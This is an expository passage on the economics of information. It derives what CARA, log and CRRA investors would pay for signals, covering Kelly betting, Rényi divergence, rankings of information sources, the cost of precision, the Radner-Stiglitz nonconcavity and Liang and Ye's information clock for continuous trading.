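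The formula for the price also has a simpler form. The term exp[−d(p‖q_s)] is the product over states of [q_s(k)/p(k)]^p(k), and by Bayes' rule q_s(k)/p(k) equals P(s|k)/P(s). The exponents add up to 1, so P(s) cancels and

buying price = −(1/b) ln Σ_s Π_k P(s|k)^p(k),

where Π_k is a product over states. For the 80 per cent signal, each message contributes √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The sum is 0.8, and −ln 0.8 is 0.223.

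When two signals are independent given the state, the sum in this formula splits into a product, so the signals' values add. A second 80 per cent signal would be worthless to someone who only has to guess the state, but it is worth another 0.223/b to the investor, who can double the bet when the signals agree and bet nothing when they disagree.

In an appendix, Cabrales and colleagues cover investors whose prior differs from the market prices. They subtract what the investor could gain by betting on the prior alone, and the prior then cancels out. The simpler formula still holds, with p(k) now standing only for the market price. A CARA investor's buying price therefore does not depend on how likely the investor thinks each state is.

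### Log utility and Kelly betting

An investor with log utility cannot let wealth reach zero in any state that might occur. Let W(k) be final wealth in state k. Maximising Σ q(k) ln W(k) subject to Σ p(k)W(k) = w gives

W(k) = w·q(k)/p(k),

so the investor spends a share q(k) of wealth on claims for state k. Expected utility is ln w + d(q‖p). Averaged over signals, the second term is

Σ P(s)d(q_s‖p) = H(p) − Σ P(s)H(q_s),

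because the average posterior is the prior. The right side, which I denotes from here on, is the expected fall in entropy. Paying f leaves the investor no worse off if ln(w − f) + I is at least ln w, so the buying price is w[1 − exp(−I)]. For the 80 per cent signal I is 0.193, and the investor pays up to 17.5 per cent of wealth.

The most a logarithmic investor would pay for a signal is proportional to wealth, so a fixed fee deters small investors. *The Logarithmic Investor's Decision to Acquire Costly Information* derives the wealth below which such an investor should not buy the signal. For the 80 per cent signal and a fee of $1,000, that threshold is about $5,700.

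Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, reached the same expression without assuming log utility. A gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money, but some of the messages are wrong. If 80 per cent are right, staking everything each time maximises expected wealth, which grows by 60 per cent a game. The gambler is almost certain to go broke, however, and has about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 20 games. Staking a fixed share h of wealth instead gives a long-run growth rate of

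0.8 ln(1 + h) + 0.2 ln(1 − h).

The expected growth rate of log wealth is highest when the gambler stakes a share h = 0.6 of wealth on each bet, where it equals 0.193, the fall in entropy. With probability one, a gambler who stakes this share eventually overtakes anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stays ahead.

Kelly stressed that the logarithm comes from reinvestment and does not depend on how the gambler values money. A gambler allowed to bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting the winnings, should maximise expected winnings.

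If the odds do not match the prior and the bookmaker takes no cut, Kelly's gambler can profit without the wire, but the wire still adds exactly I to the growth rate. A log investor's buying price therefore depends on the prior and not on market prices, the reverse of the CARA case. Arrow studied the log investor in 1971 and, as Cabrales and colleagues report, showed that if the value of information does not depend on the securities' returns, entropy gives that value.

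### Other levels of relative risk aversion

For CRRA utility in general, the best final wealth W(k) is proportional to [q(k)/p(k)]^(1/g). Write a for 1/g and Z for Σ q(k)^a p(k)^(1−a). The budget then requires

W(k) = w[q(k)/p(k)]^a/Z.

The certainty equivalent C satisfies C^(1−g) = Σ q(k)W(k)^(1−g). Since a(1 − g) = a − 1, the sum simplifies to w^(1−g)·Z^g, and therefore

C = w·Z^(g/(1−g)) = w·exp[D_a(q‖p)], with a = 1/g.

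A signal thus multiplies the certainty equivalent by the exponential of the Rényi divergence of posterior from prior, of order 1/g. Averaging over signals before any of them arrives gives the multiplier

M = {Σ P(s)exp[(1 − g)D_a(q_s‖p)]}^(1/(1−g)).

The buying price is w(1 − 1/M) and the equivalent wealth gain is w(M − 1). In the limit as g approaches 1, utility is logarithmic and M = exp(I).

The table applies this to the 80 per cent signal. Its last column gives the price for a CARA investor with the same absolute risk aversion, b = g/w, at initial wealth.

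| g | Share of wealth staked | Multiplier M | Buying price (% of wealth) | CARA price with b = g/w (% of wealth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.360 | 26.5 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.213 | 17.5 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.111 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 14% | 1.045 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The two families give nearly the same results at g = 5, because the bets are small and absolute risk aversion hardly changes over the range of outcomes. At g = 0.5 the results differ widely. The matching CARA investor stakes 139 per cent of wealth, which a CRRA investor could never do.

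The general CRRA result appears in information theory in slightly different terms. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) studies a gambler on horse races who maximises (1/β) log E[S^β], where S is final wealth divided by initial wealth. With β = 1 − g, this is the logarithm of the CRRA certainty equivalent. The paper splits this objective into three terms. The first depends on whether the odds are fair overall and is zero in the market described here. The second is the Rényi divergence of order 1/g between the true probabilities and those the odds imply. The third is a loss from betting in the wrong proportions, equal to a Rényi divergence of order g between the best bets and the actual ones. The paper also defines a conditional Rényi divergence for a gambler with side information, which equals ln M at fair odds.

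As the loss term shows, the signal's value depends heavily on the size of the bet. If an investor with g = 2 follows the 80 per cent signal but stakes Kelly's 60 per cent of wealth, final wealth is 1.6w or 0.4w. The certainty equivalent is then w, so the signal is worth nothing. If the investor stakes a third of wealth instead, the signal is worth 10 per cent of w.

*Characterisation of quantum betting tasks in terms of Arimoto mutual information* (2021) restates Bleuler and colleagues' theorem in terms of certainty equivalents. *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries* (2026) extends the analysis to bets on several lotteries at once.

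Soklakov (2018), in *Economics of disagreement*, calculates how fast such an investor's wealth should grow, which is a different question from what the signal is worth. In the present notation, the expected growth rate is

(1/g)·d(q‖p) + [(g − 1)/g]·D_a(q‖p), with a = 1/g.

With the 80 per cent signal, the growth rate is 0.193 at g = 1, 0.149 at g = 2 and 0.078 at g = 0.5. Wealth grows fastest for the log investor (g = 1), but the investor with g = 0.5 would pay the most for the signal. An investor may therefore pay a high price for a signal more because they like large bets than because they expect it to increase long-run growth.

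A similar formula holds for CARA utility if the payoff is a logarithm. In *Adversarial Thermodynamics*, Arcos, Faist and colleagues (2025) study an engine that extracts work by moving a partition in a box containing one molecule. The work is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio of volumes. For an operator with CARA utility over work, the certainty equivalent is proportional to a Rényi divergence, without the exponential. The two results are related because −exp(−r ln W) equals −W^(−r), so CARA utility over the logarithm of wealth, with coefficient r, is CRRA utility over wealth with g = 1 + r.

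### Perfect information

As the signal improves, the CARA price grows without limit, while the log investor's price levels off. At 99 per cent accuracy, the CARA price is 1.61/b and the log investor's is 47.1 per cent of wealth. At 99.9 per cent, they are 2.76/b and 49.6 per cent. The CARA price of perfect information is infinite because CARA utility is defined for negative wealth, so the investor in the model can promise any sum in the state that will not occur and collect a matching sum in the state that will.

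The log investor can spend no more than current wealth, w. At even odds, an investor who knows the state bets everything on it and doubles w for certain, so perfect information is worth half of wealth. This holds for every g because the doubled wealth carries no risk. When the probabilities are unequal, the less likely state pays more, so the winnings vary and the price depends on g again. For a prior of (0.9, 0.1), the price is 37.5 per cent of wealth at g = 0.5, 27.8 per cent at g = 1, 18.0 per cent at g = 2 and 12.3 per cent at g = 5.

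Cabrales and colleagues show that under CARA, a source has infinite value if every signal rules out at least one state, even if no signal reveals the true state. Suppose three states are equally likely and the signal eliminates the third. A bet that gains 1 in each of the first two states and loses 2 in the third is then certain to gain 1, and the investor can make it as large as they like. A log investor would pay only a third of their wealth for this information.

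The CARA value is finite if at least one possible signal rules out no state. For example, suppose a tip reveals which of two equally likely states is true, but arrives only a quarter of the time. When it arrives, the investor can win any amount, but CARA utility cannot exceed zero. The tip therefore removes at most a quarter of the original disutility, and its buying price is −(1/b) ln 0.75, or 0.288/b. Averaging the relative entropies would wrongly give infinity. Cabrales and colleagues use a three-state example to reject that average as a measure of value.

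### Two rankings of information sources

These results underlie two complete rankings of information sources. The first, which Cabrales and colleagues published in 2013, covers ruin-averse investors, whose utility falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. It also assumes that relative risk aversion never falls as wealth rises. Under that assumption, ruin aversion is equivalent to relative risk aversion of at least 1 at every wealth level. The ranking therefore covers CRRA investors with g of 1 or more but not CARA investors.

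In this ranking, source α is above source β if, at every wealth and fee at which no investor in this class would buy α, none would buy β either, whatever no-arbitrage bets are available. The log investor is the least risk-averse in the class and, by the argument that proved the earlier theorem, will buy whenever any other investor with the same wealth does. The ranking therefore depends only on the log investor's price, and hence on the expected fall in entropy.

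The other ranking, from the 2017 article, applies to a purchase, meaning a source together with its fee f. Its index is the normalised value,

NV = −(1/f) ln Σ P(s)exp[−d(p‖q_s)],

which is the b at which a CARA investor is indifferent to buying. The second theorem of Cabrales and colleagues concerns two purchases and any two investors, one uniformly less risk-averse than the other. It states that the first purchase has at least as high a normalised value as the second exactly when the less risk-averse investor always accepts the first if the other accepts the second.

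At a fee of $10,000, the 80 per cent signal has a normalised value of 0.0223 per thousand dollars. Anyone whose absolute risk aversion is at or below this figure at every wealth level buys the signal, and anyone whose risk aversion is always above it does not. For everyone else, the decision may depend on wealth. For example, a CRRA investor with g = 2 buys only if their wealth is at least $100,000. Halving the fee doubles the normalised value, so CARA investors up to twice as risk-averse would buy the signal.

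The two rankings can disagree even at the same fee, as the tip and the 80 per cent signal show.

| Investor | Price of the 80 per cent signal | Price of the tip |
|---|---|---|
| CRRA, g = 0.5 | 26.5% of wealth | 17.9% of wealth |
| CRRA, g = 1 | 17.5% of wealth | 15.9% of wealth |
| CRRA, g = 2 | 10.0% of wealth | 12.5% of wealth |
| CRRA, g = 5 | 4.3% of wealth | 6.5% of wealth |
| CARA | 0.223/b | 0.288/b |

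Entropy ranks the signal above the tip, but normalised value reverses the order. When the tip arrives, the log investor can at most double their wealth, while the CARA investor can bet without limit. For weak signals the two indices are nearly equal, because d(p‖q) and d(q‖p) are both close to ½Σ[q(k) − p(k)]²/p(k) when q is near p.

The table also shows that not all ruin-averse investors agree with the entropy ranking. Those with g = 2 or g = 5 would pay more for the tip, which never exposes them to a losing bet. Entropy identifies the source for which someone in the class would pay the most, so it is a poor guide to what a particular, more cautious investor should buy.

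The entropy ranking also depends on the prior. In an example with three states, Cabrales and colleagues compare two sources. The first always distinguishes state one from state two but gives either signal at random in state three. The second always distinguishes state two from state three but can give either signal in state one. If state three is impossible and the other two are equally likely, the first source reduces entropy more, by 0.693 against 0.117. If all three states are equally likely, the second reduces it slightly more, by 0.481 against 0.462. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no single numerical index can reproduce their ranking for all priors.

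## Buying precision once, at a convex cost

The investors in the previous section chose whether to buy a source of fixed quality. Buyers often choose the quality too, as when a fund decides how many analysts to assign to one company. If the asset's payoff is normally distributed, quality can be measured by precision, and a CARA investor's choice has a simple solution.

### What a signal of given precision is worth

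An investor with wealth w and CARA coefficient b can buy or short any number of units of one asset at a fixed price P. Money kept out of the asset earns no interest. Each unit's payoff is normally distributed with mean m and precision h₀. Before trading, the investor can buy a signal s, which equals the payoff plus independent normal noise of precision h. Given the signal, the payoff has precision h₀ + h and mean y = (h₀m + hs)/(h₀ + h).

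An investor who then holds x units has normally distributed final wealth, with certainty equivalent

w + x(y − P) − ½bx²/(h₀ + h).

This is largest at x = (h₀ + h)(y − P)/b, where it equals

w + (h₀ + h)(y − P)²/(2b).

Before the signal arrives, y is uncertain. It has mean m and variance h/[h₀(h₀ + h)], the prior variance minus the posterior variance. Expected utility at that stage is

−exp(−bw) · E{exp[−½(h₀ + h)(y − P)²]}.

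For a normal variable Y with mean d and variance V, a standard formula gives

E[exp(−½tY²)] = (1 + tV)^(−1/2) · exp[−½td²/(1 + tV)].

Here t is h₀ + h and d is m − P, so tV is h/h₀ and t/(1 + tV) is simply h₀. Expected utility is therefore

−exp(−bw) · exp[−½h₀(m − P)²] · (1 + h/h₀)^(−1/2).

Without the signal, h is zero and the last factor is 1. A fee f multiplies expected utility by exp(bf), so the investor is indifferent when exp(bf) = (1 + h/h₀)^(1/2), which gives

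buying price = (1/2b) ln(1 + h/h₀).

Neither the asset's price nor its expected return appears in this formula, because the factor containing m − P is the same with and without the signal. The average gain from the signal is larger when the asset is more attractive, but the gain also varies much more with the signal, and an investor who pays in advance bears that risk. The two effects cancel. Suppose money is in thousands of dollars, with b = 0.01, h₀ = 1 and h = 3. If the asset is fairly priced, so that m = P, the informed investor's certainty equivalent after the signal is on average 150 above the uninformed investor's. If m exceeds P by one standard deviation of the payoff, the average advantage is 300. The buying price is 69.3 in both cases.

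*Optimal Information Acquisition for Eliminating Estimation Risk* (Liang and Ye, 2024) likewise finds that the value of information to an investor who trades continuously does not depend on the interest rate or the current estimate of the return.

The formula goes back to Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. In their model the return has two independent parts, and a trader can pay to observe one of them. If n is the variance of the observable part divided by that of the other, observing it multiplies precision by 1 + n. When nobody else is informed, the break-even cost is (1/2b) ln(1 + n). (If savings earn interest, a fee paid in advance costs the trader the interest too. The printed formula leaves this out.)

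Grossman and Stiglitz were mainly interested in what happens when other traders buy the information too. Their trades move the price, and anyone can then infer part of what they know from it, so h₀ in the formula must include whatever the price already reveals. With n = 3 and b = 0.01, the information is worth 69.3 to the only person who has it. If it costs 40, traders keep buying until its value to the next buyer falls to 40. At that point, observing the return's first part multiplies an uninformed trader's precision by 2.2 instead of 4. Verrecchia (1982), in *Information Acquisition in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy*, proves that an equilibrium exists when traders gather information separately and the price partially reveals what they jointly know.

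### How much precision to buy

Let C(h) be the cost of precision h. Under CARA the fee comes straight off the certainty equivalent, so the investor maximises

(1/2b) ln(1 + h/h₀) − C(h).

An extra unit of precision is worth 1/[2b(h₀ + h)], which falls as h rises. With a convex cost the marginal cost C′(h) rises, so the two can be equal at only one point, and the best purchase solves

1/[2b(h₀ + h)] = C′(h).

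The investor buys nothing if C′(0) is at least 1/(2bh₀), because even the first unit is then not worth its cost.

Suppose C(h) = kh²/2. The condition becomes h(h₀ + h) = 1/(2bk), and its positive solution is

h = ½{√[h₀² + 2/(bk)] − h₀}.

The table sets h₀ = 1 and k = 10, with money in thousands of dollars.

| b | Precision bought | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.70 | 130.9 | 36.5 | 94.4 |
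| 0.01 | 1.79 | 51.3 | 16.0 | 35.3 |
| 0.02 | 1.16 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Doubling b from 0.01 to 0.02 halves the value of any given signal, but the investor buys only about a third less precision, since smaller purchases also have a lower marginal cost. The net gain falls by almost two thirds. Every investor in the table buys some precision because the first unit costs almost nothing. If access to the data carried a fixed charge of 20, the investor with b = 0.01 would still buy 1.79, but the one with b = 0.02 would buy nothing.

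An investor who already knows more buys less precision. With b = 0.01, an investor whose prior precision is 4 buys exactly 1 unit and gains only 6.2 after costs.

If each unit of precision instead costs a constant amount c, the solution is h₀ + h = 1/(2bc). The investor buys enough to reach a target total precision that does not depend on prior precision. At c = 10 and b = 0.01 the target is 5, so someone with prior precision 1 buys 4 units, someone with 4 buys 1, and someone with 5 or more buys none.

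### Wealth and CRRA utility

Wealth plays no part in any of this, because b is the same for rich and poor. Under CRRA, risk tolerance is w/g, and putting w/g in place of 1/b gives an approximate value of

(w/2g) ln(1 + h/h₀).

The approximation works only locally, when gains and losses are small relative to wealth. Strictly, a CRRA investor could not hold this asset at all, because a normally distributed payoff can make wealth negative, and CRRA utility is not defined there.

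The value of a signal is now proportional to wealth, but a signal of a given precision costs everyone the same. With g = 5 and the same quadratic cost, someone with $250,000 buys precision of 1.16 and spends 2.7 per cent of their wealth on it. Someone with $500,000 buys 1.79 and spends 3.2 per cent, and someone with $2.5 million buys 4.52 and spends 4.1 per cent.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1987 that the option to buy information widens inequality. As Lei (2019) summarises his argument, information is worth more to someone who invests more, while its cost hardly depends on the sum invested, so the wealthy spend a higher fraction of their wealth on it. Lei sets out to formalise and quantify Arrow's claim.

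The same mechanism affects portfolios. Surveys often find that richer households put a larger share of their wealth into risky assets, which CRRA alone cannot explain. Peress (2004), in *Wealth, Information Acquisition, and Portfolio Choice*, approximately solves Grossman and Stiglitz's model for general utility functions and shows that costly information is enough to produce this pattern if absolute risk aversion falls with wealth. In the example above, the investor with $2.5 million reaches a total precision of 5.52, against 2.16 for the one with $250,000, so for the same gap between estimate and price, the richer investor holds about 2.6 times as large a share of wealth in the asset. Peress (2011), in *Erratum*, later reported an error in the model and repaired it, without changing the conclusions, by having investors learn about the stock's mean payoff instead of the payoff itself.

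#### Why the cost does not separate under CRRA

Under CARA, the net gain is exactly the buying price minus the cost. This formula doesn't hold under CRRA, because paying the cost leaves the investor with less wealth to bet. If a signal multiplies the certainty equivalent by M, an investor who pays C for it ends with (w − C)M. The net gain over w is w(M − 1) − CM, so each dollar of cost lowers the certainty equivalent by M dollars.

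For the log investor from the previous section, a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time has M = 1.213. With wealth of 100 and a fee of 10, the certainty equivalent is 109.1, whereas subtracting the fee from 121.3 would give 111.3. For fees between 17.5 (the buying price) and 21.3 (the equivalent wealth gain), subtraction makes the signal look worth buying when buying it would leave the investor worse off.

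To choose precision correctly, the investor maximises ln[w − C(h)] + ln M(h). If ln M(h) is roughly (1/2g) ln(1 + h/h₀), the condition for the optimum is

[w − C(h)]/[2g(h₀ + h)] = C′(h).

This is the earlier condition with the cost deducted from wealth. The correction is small in the examples, where the purchase falls from 1.79 to 1.76 for the investor with $500,000 and from 4.52 to 4.43 for the one with $2.5 million.

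If the cost scales with wealth, the choice of h does not depend on wealth. For example, if a fund manager charges a percentage of the client's assets, and that percentage depends on h, all clients with the same g choose the same h.

#### Costs in units of utility

Many models subtract the cost from expected utility instead of from wealth, to represent effort or attention. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) point out in *The Cost of Information* that research on limited attention commonly assumes that cost and payoff are in the same unit. This assumption is harmless if utility is linear in money, but under risk aversion it changes who buys information.

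A log investor's utility is ln w + ln M(h). Wealth enters separately, so rich and poor buy the same precision when the cost is in utility. For other CRRA investors, the gain in utility is

w^(1−g) · [M(h)^(1−g) − 1]/(1 − g).

With g = 5, doubling wealth divides this gain by 16, so the rich buy less information than the poor, which is the opposite of Arrow's conclusion. Under CARA, the factors exp(−bw) and exp[−½h₀(m − P)²] no longer cancel, so richer investors again buy less, as do investors who face a more attractive price. A wealth effect in a model of costly information may therefore come entirely from the unit in which the cost is measured.

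### Whether the first unit is worth anything

The optimum above was easy to find because each extra unit of precision is worth less than the one before. But Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under conditions that look mild, a very small amount of information has zero marginal value. Its marginal value must then rise over some range, unless the information is useless in any quantity. Demand for information would jump as its price fell, nobody would buy small amounts, and people would tend to specialise in producing it.

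*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends the theorem beyond a finite number of states and signals. Let z measure the amount of information, with z = 0 meaning none. A small increase in z from 0 changes the probability of each signal in each state, but this makes no difference because at z = 0 the person takes the same action after every signal. The person also adjusts the action slightly, but the original action was already the best one, so the gain is only of order z².

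The argument requires the signal probabilities to change smoothly with z and the best action to stay close to the original one after every signal. Chade and Schlee give examples in which these conditions fail. Suppose someone chooses a stake between 0 and 1 on an even bet and is indifferent between all stakes. Even the weakest signal then moves the choice all the way to 0 or 1, so the first unit of information has positive value. The first unit also has positive value if it brings a small chance of learning the state for certain.

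In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) give a condition on the information source alone. If the source satisfies it, the first unit of information has zero marginal value to every decision-maker, whatever their preferences.

#### Precision, entropy and correlation

In the CARA-normal model, the first unit of precision has a positive marginal value, 1/(2bh₀). The theorem does not apply to normal signals indexed by precision because their probabilities do not change smoothly at zero precision. A signal of precision h carries the same information as √h times the payoff, plus noise of variance 1, and the slope of √h is infinite at zero.

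The result changes if the same signals are measured by their correlation with the payoff, r, or by the expected fall in entropy, I, instead of by their precision, h. Since r² = h/(h₀ + h) and I = ½ ln(1 + h/h₀), the value formula gives a different curve for each of the three measures, even for the same investor.

| Measure of information | Buying price | Slope at zero | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
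| Precision h | (1/2b) ln(1 + h/h₀) | 1/(2bh₀) | Diminishing |
| Entropy reduction I | I/b | 1/b | Constant |
| Correlation r | −(1/2b) ln(1 − r²) | 0 | Increasing |

Chade and Schlee use a signal indexed by its correlation with the state as one of their own illustrations of the theorem.

Changing the unit doesn't solve the problem, because the cost has to change units along with the value. Chade and Schlee prove that no relabelling can turn a badly behaved difference between value and cost into a well-behaved one. The investor's choice depends on how the cost rises with the quantity bought. Suppose a seller charges a constant price per unit of correlation and the best source available has r = 0.9. With b = 0.01, that source is worth 83.0, or 92.3 per unit of correlation. The investor buys the best source if the price is below 92.3 and nothing if it is above, so no price leads to a purchase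 in between.

The natural index depends on the setting. A consumer who samples a product repeatedly gains the same precision from each sample. A firm can learn about demand by moving its price away from an uninformative level z. It then observes sales equal to the distance moved times the unknown parameter, plus noise. Precision rises with the square of that distance, so the firm learns almost nothing from a tiny price change. Chade and Schlee consider it reasonable to assume equal gains in precision for consumers, but less so for firms.

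#### The role of what the investor can trade

The diminishing returns to precision also depend on the investor having only one asset to trade. Suppose the market also sells a claim on every possible payoff, priced by the prior, as in the previous section. The CARA formula derived there then gives a value of

h/(2bh₀),

which is linear in precision. With only the asset, the investor can bet on whether the payoff will be above or below the price. With the claims, the investor can also bet that it will be close to the estimate, and a more precise estimate makes that bet better. The first unit of precision has the same marginal value in both markets, but later units lose value only in the market with one asset. At b = 0.01, h₀ = 1 and the quadratic cost with k = 10, access to the claims raises the purchase from 1.79 to 5.

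Returns to precision can even increase. In another example from Chade and Schlee, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and action a pays 2a in state 0 and 2a − a² in state 1. With a normal signal of precision h, the expected payoff is 1.5 + 0.5·exp(h), so each unit of precision adds more than the last. This requires a payoff with no upper limit. Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proved that with finitely many states and actions, the marginal value of further independent observations eventually falls.

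*Rational Information Choice in Financial Market Equilibrium* (Muendler, 2005) finds diminishing returns in a different model, where CARA investors buy discrete signals and the asset's return follows a gamma distribution, which cannot be negative. The marginal value of a signal, when positive, falls with the number bought, partly because the asset price reveals the signals to everyone. Better information reduces uncertainty, raises the expected price and cuts the expected excess return, so investors eventually stop acquiring even free signals. This price effect is absent when the price is fixed.

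### What sellers charge for

The choice of cost function matters as much as the value of the information. Three common approaches make the cost depend on precision, as above, the expected fall in entropy, or the number of experiments performed.

#### Charging by entropy

Christopher Sims introduced entropy costs to model rational inattention, in which people have information in front of them but limited capacity to process it. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) describes entropy costs as one case of the posterior-separable costs that dominate this research. A posterior-separable cost is the average, over the possible signals, of a convex function of the posterior belief.

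In the CARA-normal model, if the money cost of information is proportional to entropy, at λ per unit of I, the net gain is (1/b − λ)I. An investor with b = 0.01 therefore buys as much information as possible if λ is below 100 and none if it is above. The investor buys a moderate amount only if capacity is limited or the cost is convex in I.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that when information is measured by entropy, its returns in expected utility are non-increasing, provided the person gets the most useful source for each amount of information. The proof mixes two sources. Using each half the time provides the average of their amounts of information and the average of their values, so the best source for that average amount must be worth at least as much. If the person instead gets the least useful source for each amount, small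 amounts are worthless at almost every prior.

Whitmeyer's result does not extend to buying prices. In the earlier market with two equally likely states and claims on each, a CARA investor's best use of a limited entropy reduction is a tip like the one in the previous section, but arriving with probability t instead of a quarter. The tip reduces entropy by 0.693t on average, and the gain in utility is also proportional to t. But the buying price is −(1/b) ln(1 − t), which rises from 0.288/b at t = 0.25 to 0.693/b at 0.5 and 1.386/b at 0.75. The investor would therefore pay more for each additional 0.25 of probability than for the one before.

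Behringer and Belavkin (2025), in *The Value of Information in Economic Contexts*, compute curves of this kind for several utility functions. The outcome x is positive and has an exponential prior with rate a, so its mean is 1/a. Information lets the decision-maker shift probability towards better outcomes, but a cap on mutual information (the expected fall in entropy) limits the shift. The curves show the resulting gain in expected utility and always have non-increasing returns.

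With log utility the curve is the same for every a, but with g = 1/3 it depends on a. Changing a only rescales x. This adds a constant to ln x, which cancels when the gain is calculated, but it multiplies a power of x by a factor that remains in the gain. If the curves showed the proportional gain in the certainty equivalent instead, they would be the same for every a at any value of g.

Under CARA, the value-of-information curves for different priors can cross. With b = 1, a prior with a = 1 gives a higher value than one with a = 2 when information is scarce and a lower value when it is plentiful. CARA utility has an upper limit, which is 1 in the form Behringer and Belavkin use. Uninformed expected utility is 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.33 for a = 2, so the a = 1 prior, which has the better average outcome, leaves less room for improvement.

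According to Behringer and Belavkin, Radner and Stiglitz get their result because they include information costs in the value function. This is doubtful, because Chade and Schlee get the same result with a value function that excludes all costs. The more important difference is that Behringer and Belavkin pick the best source for each amount of information, while Radner and Stiglitz take a given family of sources.

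#### Charging by experiment

Pomatto and colleagues start from the cost of producing information instead of processing it. In their comparison, rational inattention describes the effort of reading a newspaper, and their own theory describes the expense of reporting the news. They require that equally informative experiments cost the same, that the cost of two independent experiments be the sum of their costs, and that an experiment which works only half the time cost half as much. With a continuity condition, these requirements imply

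C = Σ β(i,j) · d(P_i‖P_j),

where the sum runs over ordered pairs of states, P_i is the distribution of signals in state i, and d is relative entropy. The weight β(i,j) is higher if it is harder to rule out state j when the true state is i.

Entropy costs and additive costs differ sharply for large samples. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80 per cent of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. One flip reduces entropy by 0.193, and a million flips cannot reduce it by more than 0.693. A million flips therefore cost less than four times as much as one under an entropy cost, but a million times as much under an additive cost. The additive cost is more realistic for a company that pays for each survey call.

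An entropy cost also doesn't depend on how similar two states are. Pomatto and colleagues consider people judging whether a screen of 100 dots has more blue or more red ones. Under an entropy cost and a uniform prior, they would be right equally often with 51 blue dots and 99. The additive cost, with weights that fall with the square of the distance between states, predicts more mistakes when the number of blue dots is near 50, in line with experiments.

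With those weights, a normal signal costs an amount proportional to its precision. This is the earlier case of a constant cost c, where the investor tops up precision to a target of 1/(2bc). A convex cost means that additional experiments become harder to run, for example because the investor uses the best sources first. Without some such increase, value and cost would both be linear in precision in a market with claims on every payoff, and the investor would buy either nothing or as much as possible.

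One requirement, the half-cost rule, fits poorly with risk aversion. Pomatto and colleagues justify it partly by noting that a buyer can repeat an unreliable experiment until it works, at the same expected cost as the reliable version. But a risk-averse buyer who pays in money would also care that the total cost is uncertain.

*Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) derives costs from a model in which a producer buys observations at a fixed price each and decides after each one whether to continue. It calculates the cost per copy of producing many independent copies of an experiment. With two states, this cost has the form that Pomatto and colleagues found. With three or more states, producing two different experiments together can be cheaper than producing them separately, because evidence left over from one can be used for the other.

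They also show that the better source for a given number of observations can depend on whether the buyer may stop early. In their example, the buyer must decide between two equally likely states using labels from a crowd or from experts. Each crowd label is right 75 per cent of the time. Each expert label has a 10 per cent chance of coming from an expert who is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and is otherwise blank. If the buyer must decide after exactly 20 labels, the error rate is 0.9 per cent with the crowd and 6.1 per cent with the experts, mainly because all 20 expert labels may be blank. If the buyer can stop at any point and uses 20 labels on average, the error rate is 0.0017 per cent with the crowd and 0.0005 per cent with the experts.

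## Information that accumulates while an investor trades

The investor in the previous section bought one signal, traded once and waited for the payoff. An investor who holds a share for years keeps learning about its average return, because every price movement contains a little information about it. Extra information speeds up this learning, so its value depends on both its amount and its timing. Liang and Ye derive that value for CARA and CRRA investors who trade continuously.

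### The information clock

In their model, the risky asset's return over a short time dt is

dR = μ dt + σ dW,

where μ is the mean return per year, σ is the volatility and dW is a normal shock with mean zero and variance dt. The investor knows σ but not μ, which never changes. The initial belief about μ is normal, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Savings earn interest at rate r, and the investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a final date T.

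Prices alone reveal μ very slowly. The average return over t years has variance σ²/t, so at a volatility of 20 per cent it takes 400 years of prices to reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to one percentage point. *Portfolio Optimization in a Market with Hidden Gaussian Drift* (Gabih and Wunderlich, 2023) cites an example by L. C. G. Rogers showing that even a constant mean takes centuries of data to estimate reliably.

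Liang and Ye's investor can also watch a second process, m, which is independent of μ but has correlation ρ with the price shocks. Market-wide risk is one of their examples. Suppose a share rises by 3 per cent on a day when market-wide news alone would have raised it by 2.5 per cent. Subtracting the 2.5 per cent removes noise and leaves a clearer indication of the share's mean return. In general, if m has variance dt over a time dt, subtracting σρ dm from the return leaves μ dt plus noise with variance σ²(1 − ρ²)dt. The investor can calculate ρ from how m and the price move together, without seeing the shocks.

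Each such observation has precision dt/[σ²(1 − ρ²)]. Precisions add, so the variance of the investor's belief at time t satisfies

1/var(t) = 1/σ₀² + ∫₀ᵗ ds/{σ²[1 − ρ(s)²]}.

Multiplying by σ² gives the information clock,

τ(t) = σ²/var(t) = t₀ + ∫₀ᵗ ds/[1 − ρ(s)²], with t₀ = σ²/σ₀².

The clock counts information in years of watching prices, much as a sample size counts observations. Its starting value t₀ is the number of years of prices that the initial belief is worth. With prices alone, ρ is zero and τ = t₀ + t, so the clock keeps pace with real time. With the extra process, it runs at speed 1/(1 − ρ²). (A later line of the paper puts a square root in this speed, but that is a misprint.)

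The investor's estimate of μ is a weighted average of the initial estimate and the cleaned returns:

z(t) = {t₀μ₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (dR − σρ dm)/(1 − ρ²)}/τ(t).

This is an application of the Kalman filter, the standard method of tracking a hidden quantity through normally distributed noise. With a volatility of 20 per cent and an initial standard deviation of 10 points, t₀ is 4 years. After two years of prices the clock reads 6, and the standard deviation has fallen only to 8.2 points. If m explains half the variance of the shocks, the clock runs at speed 2 and the standard deviation after two years is 7.1 points. If m explains 80 per cent, the clock runs at speed 5 and the standard deviation after two years is 5.3 points.

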